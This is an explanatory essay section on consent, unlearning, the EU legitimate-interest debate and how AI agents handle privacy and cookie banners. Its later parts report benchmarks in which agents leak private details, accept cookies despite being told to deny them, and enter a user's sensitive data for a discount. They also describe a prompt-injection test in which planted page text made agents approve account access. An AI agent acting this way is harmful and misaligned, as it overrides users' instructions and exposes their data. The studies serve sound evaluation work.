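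The request put the switch on the first screen, and users could turn it off without losing the service, which is much better than a banner that hides "reject". But one press of "Accept" answered two questions, and Anthropic had preset the answer to the second. As with other defaults, turning the switch off was much better evidence of a user's wishes than leaving it on. In the EU, a preset switch can't establish consent, because of the ruling against pre-ticked boxes.

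A switch that was off by default would produce fewer conversations but much better evidence that users consented. It still would not show consent from the people they discuss. Users ask assistants how to handle a depressed friend or a difficult boss, and those people can't consent through a switch they never see.

### What withdrawal can undo

Developers can make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it, as the GDPR requires, but the effect of withdrawal depends on where the data has gone.

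| Where the data is | What the company can delete | What may stay |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | The whole conversation | Backups for a time, and anything a court orders it to keep |
| Assistant's memory | Each detail, or all of them | Details drawn from a chat, if the user deletes only the chat |
| Data set for future training | The conversation, before the next training run | Nothing, if the company can find every copy |
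| Trained model | No separate record, because there is none | The conversation's influence on the model |

Even the first row is not fully certain. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 a US court ordered it to preserve them as evidence in the New York Times' copyright suit. The order covered users who had nothing to do with the case, and the requirement to preserve newly deleted chats lasted until September.

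Most of the difficulty is in the last row. Training adjusts billions of numbers a little in response to each text, so the developer can't look up one user's conversation and remove it. Anthropic told users that if they later turned the switch off, it would stop using their stored chats in future training, but models it had already trained would not change.

A single ordinary conversation probably leaves little trace in a trained model, but the model may reproduce a home address word for word if the address appears in hundreds of training documents. According to Euronews (2024), the European Data Protection Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying people through it is "insignificant". A model that meets this test holds no personal data to delete, although the company may still have broken the law when it collected the training data.

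The only sure way to remove a conversation's influence is to retrain the model without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a faster way to do this, called SISA. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers, for example by a vote. When someone withdraws consent, the developer retrains only the model trained on that person's data, starting from a copy saved before that data was used. In the paper's tests on two fairly simple data sets, SISA was about 4.6 and 2.5 times as fast as retraining everything.

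The saving shrinks as more people withdraw. With ten parts, one withdrawal means retraining a tenth of the system. Ten random withdrawals would affect between six and seven parts on average, and 100 would almost certainly affect all ten. Developers also build large language models as single systems rather than as groups of smaller models that vote, partly because a model that has seen only a tenth of the data tends to be worse.

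Other methods adjust the finished model to stop it producing the unwanted information. They need much less computation, but may leave the information in the model. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several of them in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). With methods designed to keep the model useful, the adjusted models retained on average 21% of the information meant to be removed. When the researchers stored the models' numbers less precisely, a routine way of saving memory, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had apparently hidden most of the information with small adjustments that rounding then erased.

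Hiding information gives a user some protection, for example by keeping her address out of a model's answers. But a company that has done only this should not tell her that it has deleted her data. France's data protection authority recommends that developers who still hold their training data retrain their models periodically to honour deletion requests, unless the effort would be disproportionate. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is realistic, given the cost of retraining.

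Developers can honor a withdrawal of consent more fully before training than after it. If a company waited 60 days before adding a conversation to its training data, a user who changed her mind within that time could withdraw it completely. At the end of the period, the company could also show her a sample of what it was about to use and ask whether she still agreed, so that she could decide about actual conversations.

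### Legitimate interest instead of consent

If people can't foresee what they agree to, can't fully withdraw, and can't agree for others, a legislator may decide that AI training needs a legal ground other than consent. The negotiating position that the EU's member states agreed in October 2026 would base AI development on legitimate interest instead.

They had opposed this in the spring. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that their draft of 15 April explicitly rejected the European Commission's proposed article on the subject. In September, IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that a later draft mentioned legitimate interest only in a recital, which explains a law but sets no rule. The October text again includes an article, numbered 88bis.

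The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, set out three conditions that a company must meet to rely on legitimate interest under current law. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Suppose a developer wants to train on all its users' chats to improve answers about travel. Better answers are a legitimate interest, but the plan would probably fail the second condition if a tenth of the chats, or invented ones, would be enough. On the third condition, the developer's case would be weaker because people discuss illnesses and divorces in chats, and stronger if it filtered out those discussions first.

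According to KIberblick, the Council's article keeps this weighing and guarantees safeguards and a right to object whenever a company uses personal data for AI. Training data could include sensitive data only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If it couldn't delete the data, it would have to keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The privacy group noyb reads the article very differently. Its *AI* (2026) calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even when the people affected were never their customers or the data is decades old. It adds that the safeguards in the article already apply without it. KIberblick's account seems closer to the wording, because the ground that the article refers to includes the weighing. But *The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network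 EDRi, objects more carefully that a special rule risks creating a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse. A regulator would indeed find it harder to rule against an interest that legislators had just singled out.

Some of the arguments for relying on legitimate interest are objections to consent. CIPL's *Legitimate Interests for Data in AI Training* (2025), which draws on discussions among data protection officers at leading companies, argues that training data sets are too large for anyone to manage consent, and that training is too opaque for people to understand what they would be agreeing to. Companies that have obtained consent may also stop asking whether the use is justified, whereas relying on legitimate interest requires them to justify it.

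CIPL adds that refusals can bias a model. If a population is half young and half old, and 80% of the young but only 20% of the old consent, old people will make up a fifth of the data. A developer may also need its own users' data to offer a model in a language with few good public texts.

The problem of third parties gives another argument for legitimate interest, because a proper weighing of interests has to include a user's brother, whom her consent leaves out. Requiring consent for public web pages that mention millions of people would amount to a ban on using them, even though some of those pages are harmless and useful.

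Another complaint is that the EU is too slow. Arnal's *AI at risk in the EU* contrasts Britain, which quickly accepted that Meta could train on its users' public data under legitimate interest, with the EU, where the EDPB took months to issue an opinion that national authorities then had to interpret. This delay is a reason for clearer guidance, but not necessarily for a new article in the law. In February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities said in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that companies can already rely on legitimate interest for AI in some cases, and that the law does not need a special provision.

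The main objection is that the company itself weighs its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. It usually does this in private, and people can object only afterwards, if they find out. The EDPB's guidelines acknowledge that scraping often happens without people's knowledge, and that a company may not have to inform each person where that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. CIPL's point about opacity also weakens its own proposal, because someone who can't understand training well enough to consent to it will struggle to decide whether to object.

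Objections may also come too late to remove data from a finished model, and under the GDPR's ordinary right to object, a company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that the Commission's proposal had mentioned an unconditional right, and that the authorities asked for clarity about when it would apply. Opt-outs can bias the data too, though less severely than a requirement to opt in.

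*Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations develop AI on personal data without consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, but these are people who would have to apply the rule and whose employers might benefit from it.

Governments disagree as well. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a data protection law that favours one technology. Of Parliament's two negotiators, Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

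The arguments for using personal data without consent are strongest where asking is impossible, as with old public web pages. They are much weaker for conversations with an assistant, because the developer can ask the user in one sentence. Neither the user's consent nor an opt-out she controls is enough for the other people mentioned in those conversations. Only actually weighing their interests, or banning the use, takes them into account.

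The Irish regulator has already taken the second course for private messages under current law. If Article 88bis passes, companies could argue that legislators have since decided in favour of training. The regulator could answer that the balancing test still applies and that private messages still fail it. A commissioner at the authority said in April that it can review whether developers apply the test correctly (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). Her brother's protection would then depend on how strictly the regulator reviews this, regardless of what she has agreed to.

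## What to rely on where consent is weak

A user's click on "Allow" may not settle what an assistant can do with her clinic letters or her brother's messages, so the assistant needs another basis for deciding. It could follow the norms of the setting the information came from, or predict how she would have answered if asked. Its developer could owe her a duty of loyalty, or a representative group of citizens could make rules for everyone.

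### Following the norms of the setting

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's rash but may not tell the patient's employer. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means secrecy or sharing as little as possible. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she also criticises notice and consent for accepting almost any practice once a company has told people about it and let them refuse.

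Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* defines the five parameters one must specify to compare a flow with the norms. Suppose the hotel user asks her assistant to move her booking back a day, and it writes to the hotel that she has a clinic appointment on Tuesday and will arrive on Wednesday.

| Parameter | Meaning | In this message |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on | The assistant, acting for a guest |
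| Recipient | Who receives it | The hotel's booking desk |
| Subject | Whom it is about | The guest |
| Type of information | What it is about | An arrival date and a medical appointment |
| Transmission principle | The condition under which it flows | The hotel needs the date to change the booking, but the clinic wrote to her in confidence |

Telling the hotel her arrival date fits the norms between guests and hotels, but mentioning her clinic appointment doesn't. Mentioning the appointment to her sister might be natural. If she needed a step-free room, the hotel would have a good reason to know that. The assistant can correct the message by deleting the few words about the appointment, without asking the user.

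Consent is only one transmission principle. Information can also flow in confidence, because a law requires it, or in exchange for money. Nissenbaum gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data gathered by Facebook. People were angry both that nobody had asked them and that such a company had the data at all. A recorded "Allow" specifies only the transmission principle, which is one of the five parameters, so it isn't enough to show whether the flow was proper.

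Agents built on recent AI models do badly on tests based on the theory. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and a calendar. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate to send to the hiring manager. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came across a sensitive background-check record while gathering the facts and included it in the message. Leak rates ranged from 32.5% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code software to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks.

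The agents were better at protecting information that looks secret. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the credit card details they were supposed to protect, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They may have learned which types of data people call sensitive without learning to consider who receives the data. An agent like this might protect the hotel user's card number but still tell the hotel about the clinic.

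These leak rates are probably much higher than they would be in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, and worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by requesting a self-contained briefing. The comparisons between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 43.6% of tasks when it ran in different software, so a developer can't judge an assistant's privacy from the model alone.

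Small error rates also add up across tasks. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. Without extra safeguards, the agents handled 68.1% to 89.5% of single tasks without a privacy violation, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. An agent that avoids violations on each task 89.5% of the time will get through six in a row without one only about half the time. Most leaks happened on tasks that the agent completed successfully, so a user who checks only whether the task is done would miss them.

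Other tests also found frequent leaks. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) found that 12 of 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. In *CI-Work* (2026), a test of workplace tasks, agents broke privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and those that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more.

Instructing an agent to protect privacy has mixed results. In tests by Staab and colleagues, a simple instruction changed the share of tasks without violations by at most 3.2 percentage points, and one model did worse with it. A privacy prompt worked better in *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), where it reduced the share of GPT-5.5's responses that contained leaks from 23.3% to 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 also leaked less with the prompt, but the share of its responses that left out something the recipient needed rose from 10.8% to 16.5%.

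Staab and colleagues had more success with a planning procedure. Before acting, the agent lists each piece of information it would send and its source. It then works out what the recipient could infer by combining that information with what they already know, and decides whether to proceed, stop or consult the user. This reduced violations on single tasks by 53% to 80%, though the agents also completed less of the work. The procedure still failed to prevent some inferences. One agent mentioned "medical hardship" to a hospital that was owed money and could look up the details in its own records.

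Consulting the user can make an agent look safer than it is. GPT-5.4 consulted on 89.4% of tasks under this procedure, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.1%. Counting every approved consultation as a success raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.9% to 98.2%. But the simulated user was another AI model that accepted most plans, so the higher score depends on the kind of approval that is in doubt.

The theory also needs someone to determine what the norms are. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine earlier projects on language models and finds that all of them used laws, policies or people's preferences as substitutes for norms. These substitutes can differ from the norms themselves. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy, and patients may dislike a doctor's duty to report infectious diseases even though it protects public health.

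The newer tests have not fully solved this problem. Guo and colleagues relied on privacy laws and on a language model playing three people with different attitudes to privacy. Tamber and colleagues asked 599 people, and any two of them agreed about whether a response leaked something 78% of the time. That is enough to identify clear violations, but in many cases an assistant still can't know whether others would share its judgement.

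A more serious objection is that existing norms may be unjust, or may not exist yet. Powerful people may have shaped the old norms to suit themselves, and there is hardly a settled norm for what software should remember about a quarrel between siblings. Nissenbaum replies that existing norms should be presumed sound but can be overridden, depending on who gains and loses from a new flow of information, how it affects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality clearly serves the purpose of medical care, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away.

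An assistant can't do that analysis in the middle of a task, so its developer has to do most of it beforehand. The theory therefore gives much clearer guidance on familiar exchanges, such as those with hotels and clinics, than on new practices such as training models on conversations, where people still disagree about what the norm should be.

### Predicting what the user would choose

Online shops recommend products by finding customers with similar tastes, a method called collaborative filtering. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) proposes using it to fill in a person's missing privacy choices. The system represents each choice as a number, finds users whose known choices are similar to the person's, and uses their answers to predict the missing ones.

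Suppose −1 means strongly against and +1 strongly in favour. The hotel user scored −1 for sharing her contacts, −0.8 for sharing her location and +0.6 for sharing her calendar. Three users with nearly the same scores gave −0.9, −0.8 and −1 for letting an assistant open medical letters. The system predicts −0.9 for her and makes a rule not to open them. It would make no rule if the prediction were close to zero, or if the users had too few choices in common to support a confident prediction. Serramia and colleagues add that asking the user directly may be better when the matter is sensitive.

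They propose this method without testing it, but they mention an earlier system that predicted privacy norms for AI assistants with 70% to 80% accuracy. An assistant that opened medical letters based on such predictions would be wrong for at least one user in five.

An assistant can also learn from its own user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, treat privacy control as an alignment problem, in which the assistant doesn't know at first what its user wants and learns from her reactions. Let *R* be a possible description of her preferences, *H* the history so far, *C* the context and *f* her latest feedback. The assistant updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

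P(*R* | *H*, *f*) ∝ P(*f* | *R*, *C*) × P(*R* | *H*).

In their example, a user wants a restaurant for an anniversary dinner. The assistant offers to search her old conversations for places she has mentioned, and she declines. Suppose it had thought there was a 50% chance that she minds such searches, and that people who mind decline 90% of the time and people who don't mind decline 20% of the time. Her refusal raises the probability that she minds to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. When she later wants a quick lunch, the assistant doesn't search her old conversations or ask again. But Zhang and colleagues would have it ask again in new or high-stakes situations where it is still unsure.

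Medicine has a similar proposal for patients who can't speak for themselves. Relatives often have to say what such a patient would want, and a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that these stand-ins were right about 68% of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate the patient's choice from surveys of what people with similar characteristics want. Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a personal version in 2024, using a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing.

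The medical argument depends on the patient being unable to answer. An assistant can usually ask its user, so the argument does little to justify guessing. A closer parallel would be an assistant that has to rebook a cancelled flight while its user is asleep. Even then, it should prefer an option she can reverse when she wakes. Critics of the medical predictor also object to deciding for someone from statistics about other people. The personal version partly avoids this problem, but it needs access to far more of the person's private life.

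Privacy predictions have a circularity problem that the survey-based medical predictor largely avoids. If clicks are poor evidence of what people want, a system that learns from clicks will repeat their errors. Serramia and colleagues observe that people accept default settings that don't match their true preferences, yet their method learns from the preferences a system already has on record, which may include those same defaults. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant could treat a phone's existing permission settings as feedback.

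More data won't correct an error that most users share. In the cookie experiment described earlier, 73% of people accepted when the banner hid "reject", but only 19% did when it hid "accept". A system trained on clicks from the first banner would predict that a typical person accepts, while one trained on the second would predict that the same person doesn't. On further clicks from their own banners, the first would be right 73% of the time and the second 81%, so both would look fairly accurate while giving opposite answers about the same population.

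Defenders can reply that the system should account for the design of the request. In Bayes' rule, the design affects the probability of the feedback, so accepting a pushy request would change the estimate very little. The system could also learn from corrections users make after seeing what the assistant did. But to discount clicks properly, the developer has to know how each design affects people, and it may not know this for permissions granted in other companies' apps.

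Another solution is to train models on people's considered judgements instead of their clicks. Tamber and colleagues showed people pairs of messages written by agents and asked which they preferred, what each message should have left out, and why. Training a small model on these judgements reduced the share of its responses that leaked information from 56.1% to 28.6%. The share that neither leaked information nor omitted anything important rose from 19.1% to 32.6%, which is still poor. The raters judged messages about invented people, so their answers show what they consider appropriate and can't replace a particular user's wishes.

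Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring an assistant on how accurately it explains a data flow rather than on whether the user agrees, so that it isn't rewarded for extracting consent. They also point out that a detailed record of someone's privacy preferences is itself sensitive, so they would keep it on the user's device where possible. This also makes it harder for a company to use those preferences against the user.

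### Owing the user loyalty

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people who rely on them ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding personal data should owe similar duties, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to AI assistants in *AI loyalty*. They call an assistant loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible and gives priority to the user's interests.

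Suppose the hotel user asks for a room near the station, and the assistant recommends one because the hotel pays the assistant's developer a commission. Under Aguirre and colleagues' criteria, the developer should remove clear conflicts like this one, or at least disclose them prominently. The developer should also publish the assistant's goals and preferably let the user adjust them, for example by giving more weight to privacy and less to price.

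They don't think disclosure alone is enough, because companies would either bury it in terms nobody reads or repeat it so often that people dismiss it.

A duty of loyalty can rule out some uses of data even when the user has agreed to them. Fiduciary law usually lets clients accept a conflict of interest after a full explanation, but an American lawyer may not represent both sides in the same lawsuit, even with both clients' consent. Similarly, a loyal developer could not use a woman's letters from a clinic to work out when she is most anxious and show her advertisements then, even if she had once pressed "Allow" on a request to personalise her experience. The developer can follow this rule without knowing how much she understood, because it knows what it does with the letters and what it earns from them.

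The case for loyalty is based on an analogy with the professions, not on tests of loyal assistants. Aguirre and colleagues argue that an assistant could be more loyal than a doctor because it has no salary or pride to protect. But its developer has financial interests. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't easily put its users first if it earns money from advertising and its directors owe loyalty to shareholders. Supporters can reply that companies already have to obey safety and consumer laws that reduce their profits, and that a clear legal duty to users would work the same way. Such a duty would require legislation, because a company's promise would not change what its directors owe to shareholders.

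Loyalty can also be criticized as paternalistic. Someone has to decide what is in the user's interests, and a company that refuses to follow her instructions for her own good may be wrong about what those interests are. She might think a €5 discount is worth sharing her location with a shop.

The reply is that loyalty restricts what the company does for its own benefit and need not limit the user's own choices. The assistant can send her location to a shop if she asks it to. But if it suggests this because the shop pays the assistant's developer €10, the developer has a conflict of interest, and the suggestion is suspect even if she gladly accepts it. This answers much of the charge, but an assistant that takes initiative still needs some idea of what is good for her. Aguirre and colleagues would ideally have it learn this from revealed preferences, which brings back the problem of learning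 from unreliable clicks.

Loyalty to the user could also harm other people. Aguirre and colleagues discuss computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that delays a secretary-general's plane so that its user can make his anniversary dinner. They answer that an assistant should reflect how much its user cares about others, give other people's interests some minimum weight, and have firm ethical limits. The minimum weight matters for the brother whose diagnosis is in his sister's inbox, since she may not care much about his interests during a quarrel.

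### Deciding together

If one person's data reveals things about others, there is a case for giving those others a say in how it is used. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public decide how companies may use personal data. The organisers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people, then draw 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who volunteer. They would balance the group by characteristics such as age and income, and possibly by attitudes to privacy.

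The members would first learn from the companies and independent experts how the proposed use works, and then discuss it with the help of a neutral facilitator. They would decide on a purpose, such as measuring advertisements, rather than on each company separately. They could accept the use, accept it with conditions or reject it, and a recommendation would need at least 75% support. If the technology or the law changed, a new group would reconsider the question.

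Kyi and colleagues imagine two assemblies. One accepts the use of browsing data to improve websites but excludes experiments on users, particularly for advertising. The other refuses to let platforms sell people's old photos to a company that trains image generators, because users could not have foreseen this use when they agreed to the platforms' terms. Its members include people who have never uploaded a photo, because they may appear in other people's pictures. Assemblies like this would give a say to people in the brother's position, who cannot get one through any button in his sister's app.

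The proposal is a design exercise, and the researchers wrote both outcomes themselves. The evidence that assemblies could work comes from other subjects, such as abortion and same-sex marriage, on which Ireland has held citizens' assemblies. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three quarters of the policies that assemblies proposed had more than 90% agreement. This suggests that ordinary people can agree on difficult questions, but it doesn't show that their agreement can replace someone else's consent.

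An assembly can agree to something a particular woman would refuse. In the cookie experiment, 18% of users strongly disliked sharing their data. If an assembly of 100 mirrored that group, the other 82 members could reach the 75% threshold without any votes from the 18. Kyi and colleagues suggest separate assemblies for people with special concerns, such as women and racialised people in the case of image generators. But people who care more about privacy than most may not belong to any group the organisers recognise.

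A better reply is that the assembly's decision need not count as each person's consent. It could work like a regulation, with authority that comes from a fair procedure, and individuals could keep the right to refuse what the assembly had accepted. Kyi and colleagues suggest recording these decisions in codes of conduct under the GDPR, or eventually creating a new legal ground for them. Under the current GDPR, a default chosen by an assembly would not be consent, because the person herself has done nothing to agree.

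Assemblies are also slow. A large one may meet for about 20 days, so it can set rules for an assistant but can't answer questions that come up during a task. Companies might also take a rejected proposal to a new assembly. If each assembly had a 20% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one of five would accept would be about 67%. Requiring companies to wait or to change the proposal before asking again would help.

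### One request, four answers

Suppose an assistant that already has access to the hotel user's inbox shows her this offer: "Share your travel dates with our partner and get 10% off your next trip." She has accepted most discounts she was offered. The answers below are plausible applications of each approach, and the assembly's decision is invented.

| Approach | Answer | Reason | How to combine it with a click |
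|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual integrity | Not without a specific agreement | Hotels and airlines sent her the dates so that she could travel | Act without a new question where a flow fits the norms of the task, and ask where it doesn't |
| Predicted preferences | Yes | She and similar users usually accept discounts | Use the prediction to choose which offers to show, but never record it as her answer |
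| Duty of loyalty | Only if the offer is good for her | The partner pays the developer a commission | Rely on her click only after dealing with the conflict, and keep some uses off limits |
| Consent assembly | Yes, if the partner deletes the dates after 30 days | Members like discounts but worry about profiling | Let the assembly set the limits, and let her refuse within them |

Prediction is the most permissive approach here and contextual integrity the least, but a different request can reverse the order. Suppose a woman who refuses nearly every request for her data has asked her sister to pick her up from the airport, and the sister writes to ask when she lands. An assistant that predicted her choice from her past refusals would withhold the time. An assistant that followed the norms between a traveller and the person picking her up would answer at once, and so would a loyal assistant.

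When these approaches disagree, the developer needs an order of priority. It makes sense to start with loyalty and any collective rules, because they limit what the company may request. The norms of the setting can then determine which data flows require asking the user a specific question. Prediction should carry the least weight, especially when a mistake could do serious harm, because it is the approach most affected by flaws in users' earlier consent clicks.

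The developer should drop the discount offer if its main effect is to earn a commission. If the offer is good for the user, the assistant can tell her about the commission and the 30-day limit, then give her two equally prominent buttons, "Share dates for this trip" and "Don't share". Her past enthusiasm for discounts may be why she sees the offer, but the assistant should leave the dates in her inbox until she presses the first button.

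## When the assistant answers consent requests for the user

The hotel user can choose between "Share dates for this trip" and "Don't share" only if she is looking at the screen. If she sends an AI agent to find a room, the agent meets the hotel's cookie banner while she is doing something else, and the agent's click may be the only answer on record. Delegated consent is consent that software gives or refuses on a person's behalf, and it is likely to become common. In January 2026 Google launched an assistant in its Chrome browser that can open websites and click on things for the user, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

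### What an agent can do with a banner

A browsing agent repeats three steps. Software describes the current page to a language model, the model chooses an action such as clicking a button, and the software carries it out. The model handles a cookie banner like any other part of the page. Some other requests, such as whether a site may send notifications, come from the browser itself. Many agents can't operate those, so the developer's settings determine the response.

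An agent can accept or refuse the cookies on a banner, or stop and ask the user. It can also ignore the banner, bypass it by reading the page's source code, or close it, which many websites count as acceptance. Its developer can also block banners from appearing. If the banner is ignored or blocked, the site gets no answer. That protects the user where tracking requires consent, but not where companies may track people until they object.

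### Eight agents looking for cheap shoes

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight popular agents on websites the researchers had built. They asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a page that linked to two other sites. One of those sites had a cookie banner with one button to accept all cookies and another to deny them all, so refusing was as easy as accepting. The researchers tried three versions of the banner.

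| Agent | Banner leaves the content visible | Banner covers the content | Nothing loads without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use with Chromium | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Amazon Nova Act | Ignores it | Accepts | Accepts |
| Browser Use with Chrome | Ignores it | Bypasses it | Accepts |
| ChatGPT Agent | Bypasses it | Closes it | Accepts |
| Claude Computer Use | Refuses | Closes it | Accepts |
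| Google Project Mariner | Asks, proposing to accept | Asks, proposing to accept | Asks, proposing to accept |
| Perplexity Comet | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Director | Closes it | Bypasses it | Refuses |
| Claude for Chrome | Ignores it | Refuses | Refuses |

Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies in at least one version. ChatGPT Agent did so even though it could have found the price in the page's source code. Claude Computer Use rejected, closed or accepted the same request depending on the layout, so it wasn't following a consistent policy on cookies. The table gives one response for each version, so it doesn't show how often an agent would repeat that response.

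With the Chromium browser, Browser Use accepted cookie banners every time because its developers had included an extension that removes the banners by accepting them. The model made no decision, so its reasoning would not show why the banners were accepted.

None of the agents sent an opt-out signal such as Global Privacy Control. If a user has turned the signal on in her own browser, sites may therefore not receive it when an agent visits them for her. Browser Use automatically allowed sites to send notifications, while ChatGPT Agent and Director automatically refused.

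Agents can also give data away without a consent request. Ukani and colleagues invented a user called Sarah and told the agents about her in an earlier conversation. Claude Computer Use and Director then entered her login details, sexual orientation and race on a page that offered a discount in exchange, although the price was already visible. When the researchers reported this, Director's developers dismissed the report and Anthropic asked for more information. The researchers did not report the cookie choices to developers.

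### How banner design and instructions change an agent's answer

In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents accept consent requests. They ran 24,120 trials on mock websites, including weather pages, shops and social feeds, where a banner blocked the page until the agent responded to it. The trials covered six models and nine banner designs. Some agents received no instruction about privacy, some were told to deny all cookies, and others were given a task framed as an emergency.

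Without a privacy instruction, agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they acted on the banner (5,213 of 6,169). When told to deny all cookies, they still accepted them in 14.4% (917 of 6,351). The table shows how these percentages varied with the design.

| Banner design | Accepted, no instruction | Accepted, ordered to deny all |
|---|---|---|
| No button to decline | 100.0% | 46.7% |
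| Pre-ticked boxes | 98.7% | 37.3% |
| Manipulative language | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 95.1% | 13.6% |
| Three colours | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| Control | 92.0% | 5.2% |
| "Invisible label" | 90.1% | 4.6% |
| "Decline" highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| "Consequence banner" | 24.6% | 2.8% |

Agents seem to be more sensitive than people to how a consent banner looks. Highlighting "decline" lowered agents' acceptance by 30 percentage points compared with the control banner, while button colour had little effect on people in the cookie experiment by Farronato and colleagues.

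If an agent knows nothing about its user's wishes, its acceptance is not evidence of them, because it would have clicked the same way for anyone. In the cookie experiment, about 35% of people did not accept all cookies on a neutral banner. If an agent accepts 84.5% of the time whoever it works for, then on about 30% of the banners it answers, it accepts when its user would not have.

Instructing the assistants to deny all cookies made them accept far less often, but the effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 88.1% to 1.8%, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 98.0% to 46.7%. With the instruction, GPT-4.1-mini accepted 8.0% of the time and o4-mini 3.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so choosing a more capable model would not have solved the problem.

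Part of the 14.4% comes from banners with no button to decline, where the agent couldn't both obey the order and get past the banner in the usual way. It should have stopped and told the user. But agents also disobeyed 5.2% of the time on the control banner. At that rate, someone who visits 53 websites a week, the average in the cookie experiment, would get nearly three unwanted acceptances a week if every site showed such a banner. Saito and colleagues point out that these acceptances are hard to reverse, because sites tend to make the setting hard to find and the agent moves on with its task.

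### Tests of newer agents

Developers have since replaced the models in these studies. Google, for example, now recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash for operating a computer. Anthropic's browser agent, which was a limited preview when Ukani and colleagues tested it, became generally available in August 2026, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of cookie banners with the current models, so the 84.5% figure may no longer hold.

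Research on other kinds of request gives some reason for concern. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 tasks on websites with dark patterns. The patterns steered the agents to the outcome the designer wanted in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. *SusBench* (2025), which inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into live websites, suggests that different agents are vulnerable to different patterns.

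In a more recent test, *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), researchers planted text on a web page to make agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 take actions outside their task, such as approving another company's access to the user's account. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs. These were deliberate attacks, so the result doesn't show how agents treat an ordinary banner. But wrongly granting account access can do much more harm than accepting an unwanted cookie.

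Developers' instructions have become stricter. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, includes a sample instruction that forbids an agent to accept cookie banners, privacy policies or terms of service unless the user confirms. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* lists clicking on an "accept cookie banner" as an example of a risky action. OpenAI tells developers that "the model's request to act is not user permission", and that they should enforce permissions in the software around the model rather than rely on instructions alone. The results of Saito and colleagues support that advice, since assistants still accepted some requests when plainly told not to.

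### Whether the click is the user's consent

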